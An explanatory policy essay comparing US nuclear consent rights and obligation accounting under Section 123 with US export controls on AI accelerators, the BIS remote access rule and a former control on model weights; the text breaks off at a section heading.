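# Nuclear consent rights as a model for controlling exported AI chips

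## How US nuclear consent rights work, and what is being compared with them

When the United States sells nuclear fuel or a reactor abroad, the receiving government promises not to do certain things with the goods without US approval. The most important of these are transferring the material to another country and separating plutonium from used fuel. The US right to approve or refuse such acts is called a consent right. It has little effect on the buyer while the fuel is in a reactor or storage pool, but becomes important when the buyer wants to do one of the restricted acts. A similar right could in principle apply to accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, giving the exporting state a say over how foreign data centers later use them.

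In 1977 Japan needed American approval to separate plutonium from spent fuel of US origin at its Tokai-mura plant, even though both the fuel and the plant were in Japan. State Department officials, in the briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, described the talks as "prolonged and difficult". They wrote that the issue became "highly emotional in Japan", which then relied on Middle Eastern oil states for 75 percent of its energy resources. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that the plant could process 99 tonnes of spent fuel. As a condition of the approval, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the plant had to store the separated plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into new reactor fuel. The two governments later extended the arrangement to the end of April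 1981.

Other requests attract almost no attention. In May 2025, a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, described a shipment of 186 spent fuel assemblies from OPAL, an Australian research reactor, to the La Hague plant in France for reprocessing. The assemblies held about 425 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium. The notice describes both as "U.S.-obligated", which means that US consent rights apply to them wherever they are and whoever owns them. The term does not by itself show that an American company made the fuel.

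The consent right applies to reprocessing because reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and reprocessing separates it. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and keeps a reactor running. Enrichment raises that share to the few percent that most power reactors need, or to the much higher levels useful for bombs. During irradiation, the technical term for the fuel's exposure inside the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. This is how the OPAL assemblies came to contain plutonium. Plutonium is hard to extract from spent fuel because the fuel is intensely radioactive and, in OPAL's case, the plutonium weighed less than a hundredth as much as the uranium around it. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can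 then be used in new reactor fuel or a weapon.

### What a partner has to promise

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars significant US nuclear exports to any country that lacks a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, with the United States. The Arms Control Association, in *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, counted 26 of these agreements in January 2019, covering 49 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

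Congress set the minimum content of nuclear cooperation agreements in Section 123a, which lists nine conditions and is codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. In these conditions, "special nuclear material" roughly means plutonium and enriched uranium.

1. Safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to detect diversion to weapons, continue on everything transferred and on special nuclear material used in it or produced through it, for as long as it stays under the partner's jurisdiction or control.
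2. A partner without nuclear weapons keeps IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that involve no American goods. Continued US supply depends on this.
3. The partner uses nothing transferred, and no special nuclear material produced through it, for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of its goods, and of special nuclear material produced through them, if the partner detonates a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
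5. The partner does not retransfer the goods without US consent.
6. The partner keeps the material physically secure.
7. The partner does not reprocess or enrich the material, or alter it in certain other ways, without prior US approval.
8. The partner stores plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 percent only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
9. If the partner uses sensitive nuclear technology from the United States (know-how for an enrichment or reprocessing plant, for instance) to build a facility or make material, all of these requirements apply to the result.

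Some of the conditions have exceptions. The return condition, for example, does not apply to agreements with nuclear-weapon states.

Consent rights in the strict sense come from the conditions on retransfer, reprocessing and storage. Under the retransfer clause, the partner guarantees that covered items "will not be transferred to unauthorized persons or beyond the jurisdiction or control" of the partner "without the consent of the United States". The clause covers nuclear material, classified nuclear data, reactors and other facilities, and the special nuclear material produced using them. Shipping fuel to another country therefore requires US consent even if no sale takes place, while a sale between two authorized companies inside the partner country does not.

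The reprocessing clause bars the partner from letting covered material be "reprocessed, enriched" or "otherwise altered in form or content" without "the prior approval of the United States". Reprocessing and enrichment need approval for all covered material, but other alterations need it only for plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 percent, and material that has been irradiated. Congress left ordinary industrial handling out of the requirement, so a foreign factory can press fresh low-enriched uranium into fuel pellets without US approval.

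Short summaries of the nine conditions tend to be imprecise about such limits. In the Arms Control Association's version, for example, the right of return arises when a partner violates an IAEA safeguards agreement, but the U.S. Code requires that the partner "terminates or abrogates" one. A country that cheated on inspections but kept its agreement in force would be in breach, but this clause alone would not let the United States demand the fuel back.

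### What Congress changed in 1978

The Tokai-mura settlement came six months before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act took effect on 10 March 1978 and rewrote Section 123 into its present form. According to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code, the conditions on peaceful use, retransfer and physical security came from older provisions, and Congress added the other six. Prior approval of reprocessing therefore became a general statutory requirement only in 1978.

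American consent rights were older than that, as Japan's case shows, but they varied from agreement to agreement and officials used them loosely. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, writes that agreements generally required US consent for retransfer and reprocessing, that partners applied on the MB-10 form, and that officials granted the requests "almost as a matter of course". Greenberg argues that the executive branch later gave away much of what Congress had secured, but his account of the years before 1978 does not depend on that argument. It rests on a 1979 law-review study and on the hearings of the time, at which Jonathan Bingham, one of the main House sponsors, complained of vague agreements with no criteria. According to the House report on the bill, it would replace "variable controls" with a "clear and simple right".

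The older law already required a guarantee against retransfer, but with an exception for whatever the agreement itself might specify. Congress tightened the retransfer clause by replacing that exception with a requirement for US consent.

The 1978 Act also went beyond Section 123. It created a procedure for deciding on consent requests, gave Congress a role in reviewing export licences, and provided for cutting off exports to a country that tested a nuclear device or violated its safeguards agreement. Congress could not rewrite agreements already in force with other governments, so it asked the President to renegotiate them, according to *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, testimony published by the Wisconsin Project. These consent rights depend on the partner's guarantee, so a partner that had given a weaker guarantee under the old law had to be persuaded to give a stronger one.

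### From agreement to licence to consent

Years can pass between two governments agreeing to nuclear cooperation and one of them asking to reprocess spent fuel. US law divides this process into separate decisions by different officials.

The process starts with an agreement, which does not itself transfer any fuel. It sets terms and authorizes cooperation without guaranteeing that any will take place, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2026) in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer. The Secretary of State negotiates the agreement with the technical help and concurrence of the Secretary of Energy, and consults the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses civilian reactors. The State Department then explains how the draft meets the nine conditions and whether its controls are adequate in a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which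 has a classified annex. The President must determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and pose no unreasonable risk to it. The process takes an average of 400 days from first memorandum to entry into force, and a decade or more for some new partners, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

Congress reviews the agreement before it takes effect. For any agreement that covers reactors above five thermal megawatts, or fuel for them, the President consults the foreign affairs committees of both houses for at least 30 days of "continuous session" and then submits the agreement to Congress for another 60. (Kerr and Nikitin give the reactor limit in electrical megawatts, but the statute uses thermal megawatts. A reactor's heat output is about three times its electrical output.) The 90 days include weekends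 but not adjournments of more than three days, and the count starts again if Congress ends its final session before the period is up. Committees must hold hearings, and a committee that has not reported the relevant resolution within 45 days automatically loses control of it.

If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it may enter into force at the end of the period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Outright rejection is unlikely because such a resolution needs either the signature of the President, who proposed the agreement, or enough votes to override a veto. Until 1985, Congress could block an agreement more easily by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President, but the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* had put vetoes of that kind in legal doubt.

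The President may also exempt an agreement from one or more of the nine conditions after finding that the condition would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize security. The agreement then takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it, rather than taking effect unless Congress blocks it. Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement now in force as non-exempt, although Congress passed a law in 2006 exempting cooperation with India from some of the requirements. A negotiator who wants to drop the reprocessing clause therefore needs both houses to vote in favour.

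Once the agreement is in force, each export still needs its own licence or other authorization. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and fuel using criteria that partly repeat the agreement: safeguards must cover the goods, and the recipient must protect them and not retransfer or reprocess them without prior US approval. The commission therefore checks that the consent right exists before the fuel leaves the country. If the commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can still authorize it by executive order, but Congress must first have another 60 days to review the order.

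Consent is the last step, needed when the foreign holder wants to do one of the acts in the clause. The Secretary of Energy decides, under a procedure that the law calls a subsequent arrangement. Section 131 in the U.S. Code also requires the United States to give "timely consideration" to requests for reprocessing. The first test came in August 1978, when Japan asked to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. By late September the House Committee on International Relations had opened hearings on the pending applications, *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1978), chaired by Bingham.

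Greenberg sees this sequence as a way to guarantee a "second look". When the United States issues the licence, nobody knows what the partner's government, region or reprocessing technology will be like in fifteen years. Requiring consent later lets the United States decide once it knows. Greenberg and successive administrations have disagreed about whether the law also allows it to decide fifteen years ahead.

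### What a consent right is, and its neighbours

A consent right is an exporting state's right to approve or refuse a specified later act involving an item already held abroad. The origin state is the one whose export, technology or equipment gives rise to the right, and the host state is the one whose territory the item is in.

Under this definition, the right covers only named acts, so the United States has no general power to tell a Japanese utility how to run its reactor. It applies to items that have already been exported, which the origin state can no longer simply withhold. The default is refusal, so the host state may not reprocess if Washington does nothing. An exporter that could object only to acts it learned about would have a much weaker right.

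People often confuse consent rights with safeguards because the same agreements contain both. Safeguards are third-party verification, in which IAEA inspectors count and measure nuclear material. Kerr and Nikitin quote the agency's model agreement, which says the "exclusive purpose" is to verify that no material goes to nuclear weapons. Reprocessing for a civilian fuel programme is not diversion, so a country can declare its plant, separate plutonium in front of inspectors and stay in good standing with the IAEA. But if the fuel is US-obligated and the United States has not agreed, the country has broken its promise to the United States. A consent right also supplies no inspectors, so the origin state must rely on others or its own intelligence to learn whether the host state has acted without asking.

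An export licence differs from a consent right mainly in timing. It determines whether the fuel may leave, while the exporter can still keep it at home. A licence can include conditions on later conduct, and nuclear export licences depend on them, but granting a licence does not settle what the holder may later do with the spent fuel.

A buyer's promise about end use is closer to a consent right. An example is the peaceful-use condition in Section 123, which rules out explosives and military purposes. Such a promise fixes the permitted uses when the deal is signed, which works when everyone already knows which uses are unacceptable. Reprocessing is harder to classify in advance, because it can be a reasonable way to manage spent fuel in one country and a step towards a bomb in another, and a country's situation can change. A consent right lets the US wait to decide until the buyer asks to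 reprocess.

The consent right stays with the material even if the foreign buyer holds full title to the fuel and sells it to another authorized company in its own country. Leasing the fuel would give the United States more control, because an owner can limit use by contract and take the fuel back when the lease ends. A consent right gives no such general claim, and under the statutory condition the United States may ask for the material back only after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards.

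### Why the right can outlast the agreement

Most 123 agreements run for 30 years, and some do not renew automatically. Argentina's expires in October 2027 unless the two governments extend it. Spent fuel and the plutonium in it last far longer. If every obligation ended with the agreement, a partner could store its fuel until the agreement lapsed, or terminate the agreement early, and then reprocess the fuel without US consent.

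Congress explicitly closed that exit for safeguards. The guarantee in the first of the nine conditions must hold "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", even if the agreement is terminated or suspended. It lapses only when the material or equipment leaves the partner's jurisdiction or control, which requires US consent under the retransfer clause.

The statute has no matching phrase for consent rights. The retransfer and reprocessing clauses set no end date, so one can read their guarantees about particular material as lasting as long as the material does. But the contrast with the safeguards clause suggests the opposite, so negotiators who want consent rights to outlast the agreement have good reason to write that into it. The rights can therefore outlast the agreement, as the logic of the system requires, but whether they do depends on what the two governments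 signed. An exporter of anything else would face the same drafting problem if it wanted continuing rights.

### Accelerators, rented computing and the export rules

The chip side of the comparison starts from a different technology and a different body of law. An accelerator is a chip built for the huge numbers of simple calculations, many of them done at once, that go into training an AI model and into running it afterwards. Operators install accelerators by the thousand in servers, and house the servers in data centers: buildings with the electricity, cooling and network connections to keep them all working. ("AI chip" means the same thing as accelerator.)

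A company can rent this computing power from a data center operator, possibly on another continent, instead of owning it. The tenant sends its program and data over the network, the operator's machines run the program, and the results come back the same way. If the job was to train a model, the result is a file containing the trained model. The accelerators stay in the data center under the same owner, and a different tenant may be using them the next day. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), similarly describes remote access as using another company's chips without receiving the hardware, software or technology behind them.

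That arrangement did not fit well into US export law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, govern dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. They cover commodities, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. Rented computing time is none of these, and BIS used to advise that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", a position that WilmerHale calls widely cited.

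The *National Law Review* article *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that in the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. BIS now maintains that its rules had covered such rentals since 2023. The article also reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers during this period. It acknowledges that some of those chips were probably smuggled on into China but does not estimate how many, so the import figures are weaker evidence of rentals than they seem.

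Though the EAR had trouble with services, they apply to many goods that have never been in the United States. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, a product made abroad can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant with essential American equipment. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* notes that this can hold even for products with no US-origin content. This matters a great deal for accelerators because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading ones.

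The regulations also apply after an item reaches its first buyer. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within a single foreign country. If a Malaysian operator buys accelerators, sending them to a sister company in Indonesia would be a reexport, and selling them to another firm in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. Either may need a BIS licence, depending on the chip, the country, the recipient and the purpose. Because a change of end use counts as a transfer, an operator may need a licence to use its chips for a new purpose even if they never move.

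BIS built on that last feature in its interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips to data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies, chiefly those headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or with a parent there (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). If the chips are already abroad, the operator must get authorization from BIS before it starts to serve such a customer above the limit (*National Law Review*, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

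Under the definition, the BIS rule is already a consent right in form, because the holder of an item abroad needs a government's approval for a specified later act. A reexport licence does for chips roughly what the retransfer clause does for fuel, and a licence for a change of use is the closest equivalent to the reprocessing clause. This comparison is an analogy, not BIS's own account of its rule. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, and did not mention nuclear trade in its announcement.

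The legal texts alone show that the duty to ask has a different source in each case. Japan had to ask about Tokai-mura because its government had agreed to do so. A US regulation imposes the duty directly on the Malaysian operator, whether or not the Malaysian government knows about the rule.

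## Which items the right follows: origin, mixing and products of use

A Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium may send it to Canada for conversion into uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, then to France for enrichment and to Japan for fabrication into fuel. In its 2023–24 annual report, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) describes a route like this as not unusual. The plants along the way mix the uranium with material from other mines, after which nobody can tell which atoms came from Australia. A government with a consent right over its uranium therefore needs a rule for deciding what the right covers after mixing.

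### How nuclear material becomes US-obligated

Nuclear material becomes US-obligated when an American supplier exports it under a 123 agreement, even if it was mined elsewhere. It can also become US-obligated through processing. According to *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) in 2000–2001, the United States and Canada attach an obligation to material that they upgrade. Australian uranium enriched in the United States therefore becomes US-obligated and stays Australian-obligated as well. ASNO, Australia's safeguards office, recorded 443 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium going to the United States for enrichment in 2023.

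Using US-supplied equipment can also create the obligation. Suppose a utility loads fuel made entirely from Kazakh uranium, enriched in Russia, into a reactor that the United States supplied under a 123 agreement. The plutonium that forms in the fuel is US-obligated, even though the uranium has never been in the United States. As Kerr and Nikitin summarize it, the reprocessing condition in Section 123 covers material produced with transferred facilities as well as with transferred material. The condition on sensitive nuclear technology similarly covers plants built with American know-how.

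Other exporters write similarly broad agreements. The nuclear cooperation agreement between the United Kingdom and Australia, published by the UK Government (2018), covers transfers of non-nuclear material, equipment, components and technology as well as nuclear material. The usual example of non-nuclear material is heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. ASNO's accounts for the end of 2023 list more than ten tonnes of heavy water and deuterium in Australia that carry obligations to other countries.

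The same accounts show how far an exporter's rights can extend. Australian obligations then applied to almost 239,000 tonnes of material abroad, about 63 percent of it depleted uranium, the low-value remainder from enrichment. Reactors abroad had made plutonium from the exported uranium, and the obligations also covered 232 tonnes of it in irradiated fuel and 11.1 tonnes of separated plutonium in the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

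### Counting quantities instead of atoms

Governments can keep such accounts because uranium is fungible, meaning that one atom of an isotope is as good as any other. Australia gains nothing by controlling the particular atoms its mines produced if it controls the same amount of the same material. ASNO sets out two bookkeeping principles that the whole industry uses.

When a plant mixes Australian-obligated nuclear material with other material, the two cannot be told apart, so under the equivalence principle an equivalent quantity of the mixture counts as Australian-obligated. The holder may not substitute lower-quality material, such as natural or depleted uranium in place of enriched. Otherwise, a company could shift the obligation onto its depleted uranium and keep its enriched uranium free of it.

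Under the proportionality principle, if obligated material makes up a certain share of what goes into a plant or reactor, the same share of the output is obligated. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* reproduces an official comparison with a bank, whose depositors expect a correct balance but not the same notes and coins they deposited.

If 60 percent of the fuel in a reactor is US-obligated and the used fuel contains 9 kilograms of plutonium, then 0.60 × 9 = 5.4 kilograms of that plutonium is US-obligated. This assumes that the obligated fuel and the rest had similar enrichment and spent a similar time in the reactor, since both affect how much plutonium forms.

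The 5.4 kilograms is an accounting balance, and nobody could set those particular atoms aside. If a plant separates the 9 kilograms and blends them with 21 kilograms of plutonium that has no US obligations, 18 percent of the blend is US-obligated. A fuel factory that takes 10 kilograms of the blend receives 1.8 kilograms of US-obligated plutonium. But if the reactor itself came from the United States under an agreement, all 9 kilograms are US-obligated, whoever supplied the fuel, because all of the plutonium formed through the use of American equipment.

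Several governments can hold rights over the same material. For instance, half of the US-obligated fuel in the example might have begun as Australian uranium and been enriched at an American plant.

| Share of the fuel | Obligations | Plutonium in the used fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Australian and US | 2.7 kg |
| 30% | US only | 2.7 kg |
| 40% | Neither | 3.6 kg |

The American account shows 5.4 kilograms and the Australian account 2.7. The Australian 2.7 kilograms are also in the American account, so the two accounts cover 5.4 kilograms in total, not 8.1. The utility needs permission from both governments to reprocess the 2.7 kilograms. DFAT calls this overlap "multi-labelling" and says that it is common and that a significant proportion of Australian-obligated material is also US-obligated.

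A partial obligation can also give a government control over more than its share. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, so if 60 percent of the uranium in a pellet is US-obligated, the plant cannot leave that part untouched and reprocess the rest. If the obligated and unobligated uranium were mixed when the factory made the fuel, the utility in practice needs US approval to reprocess any of it, unless it can assign the obligation to equivalent fuel elsewhere.

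Obligations can be reassigned to other material because they exist only in the accounts. Operators and regulators record an obligation code for each batch, identifying the government or governments with rights over it. In an obligation exchange, also called a flag swap, two holders trade the codes on equal quantities of equivalent material without moving the material. A utility with Australian-obligated uranium in Canada and unobligated uranium of the same kind in France could have the two codes swapped instead of shipping either batch across the Atlantic. An exchange changes which stock a government has rights over, so a supplier has good reason to insist on approving exchanges, or at least on being told about them.

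ASNO works out the Australian balance from its partners' reports, shipping documents, and calculations of process losses, uranium consumed and plutonium produced. The detailed procedures are in administrative arrangements that supplement each treaty, and ASNO describes these arrangements as confidential. It calls the reporting labour-intensive and began work in 2023 on a common format for all its partners. Inspectors can compare such accounts with the material at a plant, but only the accounts determine whose material it is.

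Critics of uranium exports have objected that equivalence cannot keep Australian atoms out of weapons. DFAT replies that because the atoms are identical, a military programme drawing uranium from a stream that includes Australian-obligated material gains nothing in quantity or quality from that material. This is a good answer to the worry about atoms but a weaker one to the worry about substitution, since a country short of uranium could burn imported fuel in its power stations and save its own for weapons. DFAT could point out in 2001 that every nuclear-weapon state eligible for Australian uranium had stopped producing fissile material for weapons. Australia has since concluded an agreement with India, which has announced no such halt, and ASNO lists India among the holders of Australian-obligated natural uranium.

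### Chips keep their identity

Accelerators need much less of this bookkeeping because they do not mix. A chip remains a distinct object until it is scrapped, even if it is built into a server and resold. A government can therefore specify which chips its rule covers without designating equivalent ones, and it would gain little from trading obligations between chips.

US rules attach to the chip much as US obligations attach to nuclear fuel. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote access rule applies to later changes of use even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. A Malaysian company that buys used accelerators from a bankrupt competitor therefore also takes on the duty to ask BIS about such changes.

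The rule passes the duty along by notice and has no counterpart to obligation codes. According to the National Law Review, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered items without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS authorization. If a seller fails to do so, there is no central account in which a missing chip would show up as an imbalance.

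The remote access rule is stricter than ordinary export law when a chip is built into a larger product. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if its controlled American content is below a set share of its value, called the de minimis level. For most destinations, that level is 25 percent. If a foreign manufacturer built $10 million of US-origin accelerators into a $50 million prefabricated data center, the American content would be 20 percent, so under the ordinary rule the manufacturer could sell the unit abroad without regard to the EAR.

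The remote access rule removes that option for the uses it restricts. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because it applies to covered US-origin items inside a foreign-made product, however small their share. According to Holland & Knight, sellers lose the de minimis exemption at any stage from the product's development to its final use if they have reason to know that it will serve a restricted purpose.

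Nuclear accounting needs no de minimis level for mixtures, because a small American share carries a proportionally small obligation. Ordinary export law ignores a small share but regulates the whole product once the share is large enough. The see-through provision applies to a product that contains the chips, whatever their share. This is practical only because the chips remain separate objects inside the product, which makes the accelerator exporter's task easier in this respect than the uranium exporter's.

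Proportional accounting becomes relevant again when an operator pools its hardware. A data center might get 60 percent of its computing power from chips under US rules and the rest from Chinese chips, with software assigning each customer's work to whichever machines are free. The operator could then record 60 percent of each customer's computing time as US-controlled, just as a utility records 60 percent of its plutonium. It could also track use more precisely than the utility by reserving particular machines for particular customers, because chips, unlike uranium, can be told apart.

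The substitution problem also applies to chips. A Chinese company that rents American accelerators for harmless work frees its own chips for other work, and accounting for the rented chips will not reveal that other work.

### Which state is a chip's origin state?

An American company designs an accelerator, and a factory in Taiwan makes it, printing the finest circuit patterns with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced kind. At least three governments could claim to be the origin state.

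Under US law, the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to chips made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant with essential American equipment. The version for advanced chips is Section 734.9(h) of the EAR, which still applies to every destination under the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) had already added further rules of this type for chips and chipmaking equipment.

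Both ways an accelerator can fall under the chip rule have counterparts in nuclear law. An accelerator made with American design software resembles an enrichment plant built with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States. An accelerator made in a factory with American equipment resembles plutonium produced in an American reactor, where the equipment alone creates the obligation. These parallels are an inference from comparing the rules. The legal basis differs, because the chip rule does not need an agreement between governments.

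In announcing the remote access rule, BIS described what it protects as "sensitive American technology" and made no distinction by place of manufacture. US controls can apply even when the designer is not American. Under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight, chip factories and packaging firms anywhere in the world need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorized the designer. Only designers based in Taiwan or two groups of mostly allied countries can obtain authorized status. Holland & Knight single out Israeli companies as likely to suffer immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need a US licence to deliver chips to the Israeli company that designed them.

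A manufacturer cannot easily avoid the controls by classifying its product as less advanced, because the rules presume that certain advanced logic chips are data center accelerators unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. BIS has regulated manufacturers' checks since its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption.

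None of this gives Taiwan or the Netherlands a reason to accept the United States as the only origin state. Under nuclear principles, Taiwan could claim rights because it turns silicon into accelerators, much as the United States claims rights over the uranium it enriches. The Netherlands could claim them because it supplies essential equipment. All three claims could be valid at once, as Australian and American claims are for the same nuclear fuel. A data center in Malaysia would then need permission from all three governments for a restricted use.

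The Dutch government requires licences for exports of advanced chipmaking machines, but it appears to have no rule covering the finished chips once they are in foreign data centers. Taiwan controls exports of some chips without claiming a general right over how foreign operators later rent them out. The United States is the sole origin state in practice because it alone has asserted such a right. If the others did the same, an operator could receive contradictory answers about the same machine, because chip exporters have no shared accounts and no common list of restricted uses. Uranium exporters have solved this problem by reporting to each other under paired agreements.

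### Model weights as a product of use

Nuclear consent rights cover both the goods that the exporter shipped and the plutonium that later forms in the fuel. They would be far less useful if they covered only the shipped goods. They do not cover the electricity that the reactor is run to produce.

Besides the service an accelerator provides, training a model on it creates a more durable product, a file of numbers called weights that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the chips that trained it. If accelerators correspond to nuclear fuel, the weights correspond to the plutonium produced by using that fuel. The United States briefly had a rule built on the same logic, although its published summaries do not mention nuclear law.

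BIS introduced the control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025. The framework created a new category on the US control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). Mondaq (2025) puts the threshold at 10^26 computational operations in training. Exporting or reexporting such weights, or transferring them within a foreign country, would require a licence, whatever the destination.

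A new foreign direct product rule, Section 734.9(l), extended the control to certain weights that a developer produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, even if the weights had never been in the United States. For example, if a factory in Taiwan used American technology to make chips, and a Brazilian company trained a model on those chips in a data center in Brazil, the company would have needed BIS's permission to send its own model to a customer in another country. The American link was the technology used to make the chips.

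BIS made two exceptions to the rule, according to Mondaq. The first generally let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied and partner countries move controlled weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have the best rival claims to be a chip's origin state, were both on the list, so their companies would rarely have needed a licence. The second exempted models with openly available weights, so a developer could remove a model from the control by publishing it, an option that holders of plutonium don't have.

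The control on weights was never really tested, so it shows that BIS could draft a right over the products of chips, but not whether such a right would have worked. The framework took effect on 13 January 2025 but did not require compliance until 15 May, according to JD Supra (2025). BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the framework. The remote access rule formally removed both ECCN 4E091 and Section 734.9(l) in November 2026.

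### Why shares do not work for weights

A regulator applying nuclear accounting to model weights would soon have to deal with models trained on chips of mixed origin. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 equally fast accelerators, 600 under US rules and 400 Chinese. Under the proportionality principle, 60 percent of the model should be US-obligated, but it is hard to say what 60 percent of a model is.

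In a simple form of parallel training, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of the data. It calculates a correction to the weights, the system averages the corrections from all the chips, and every copy receives the same update. With *N* chips, one step is

*w*(next) = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

where *w* stands for all the weights, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the corrections from the individual chips, and *η* sets the size of the step. Each correction can alter every weight. It also depends on the current value of *w*, which already reflects the corrections of all the other chips in all the earlier steps. After many thousands of steps, one can truthfully say that 60 percent of the calculations ran on the 600 chips, but no group of weights came from them.

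Nobody can identify the US-obligated atoms in a batch of plutonium either, but proportionality still works there because any 5.4 kilograms of the batch will do. The holder can store that amount under US conditions and use the other 3.6 kilograms, and each part is worth roughly its share of the whole. A developer who locked away 60 percent of a model's weights would be left with a file that does not work, so permission to send the model abroad has to cover all of it or none of it.

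A government can still adopt an all-or-nothing rule. It could claim the whole model if even one covered chip was used in training, but this would give the United States rights over models trained almost entirely on non-American hardware. Or it could set a cut-off at half the computation, but developers would then have an incentive to run 51 percent of the work on other chips. BIS uses this kind of cut-off elsewhere. Holland & Knight report that, under BIS's reading of an older control, a company counts as the primary remote user of a data center if it uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power. The percentage determines whether the control applies, without dividing the data center into controlled and uncontrolled parts.

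Copying is a deeper problem because it would undermine even a rule that covered every model. Nuclear accounting relies on conservation of material, so a plant's opening stock plus receipts and production, minus shipments and losses, should equal its closing stock. If 2 kilograms of plutonium leave without a record, the plant has 2 kilograms less than its accounts show. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the files on the developer's servers finds nothing missing, however many complete copies have been made.

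The copies also contain no record of whether an American or a Chinese chip computed the weights, which are only a list of numbers. The developer could keep signed training logs, and the data center's records might confirm which machines ran the job, but that evidence stays with the developer and the operator. A customer who receives the file third-hand cannot derive it from the weights, and a seller who wants to hide the American link can leave the logs out.

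Further training would lengthen the chain, because a second company could adapt a controlled model on its own chips or train a new model on the controlled model's answers. In the nuclear case, Australia's agreements extend obligations to material generated from obligated material, and physics limits how much plutonium a given quantity of fuel can yield. No comparable limit applies to a model's answers, and a regulator would have to decide at which generation of models the American claim ends.

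Washington still sought to control AI models after it removed ECCN 4E091. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones and disabled the models for everyone. Because the directive went to the models' developer, officials did not need to establish which chips had trained them. The same method offers little help with a foreign developer whose only connection to the United States is its hardware.

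For those developers, the remote access rule works by controlling the chips. Holland & Knight report that, according to the rule's preamble, the licence requirement also extends to data centers that rent computing power to an intermediary. It applies if the exporter has reason to know that the intermediary is training models for, or supplying them to, a company from China or another restricted country. BIS can refuse a licence for the hardware because of where a model is likely to go, but the rule creates no separate right over the finished weights.

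## Which uses need consent: separating plutonium and renting out computing power

Under nuclear consent rights, a utility can run its reactor freely but needs consent for a few later steps, such as reprocessing spent fuel. Data centers have no equally obvious point where ordinary use ends, because AI chips do much the same arithmetic on every job. A government that wants continuing rights over exported chips therefore has to decide which uses should require its consent.

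### Why nuclear consent covers only a few steps

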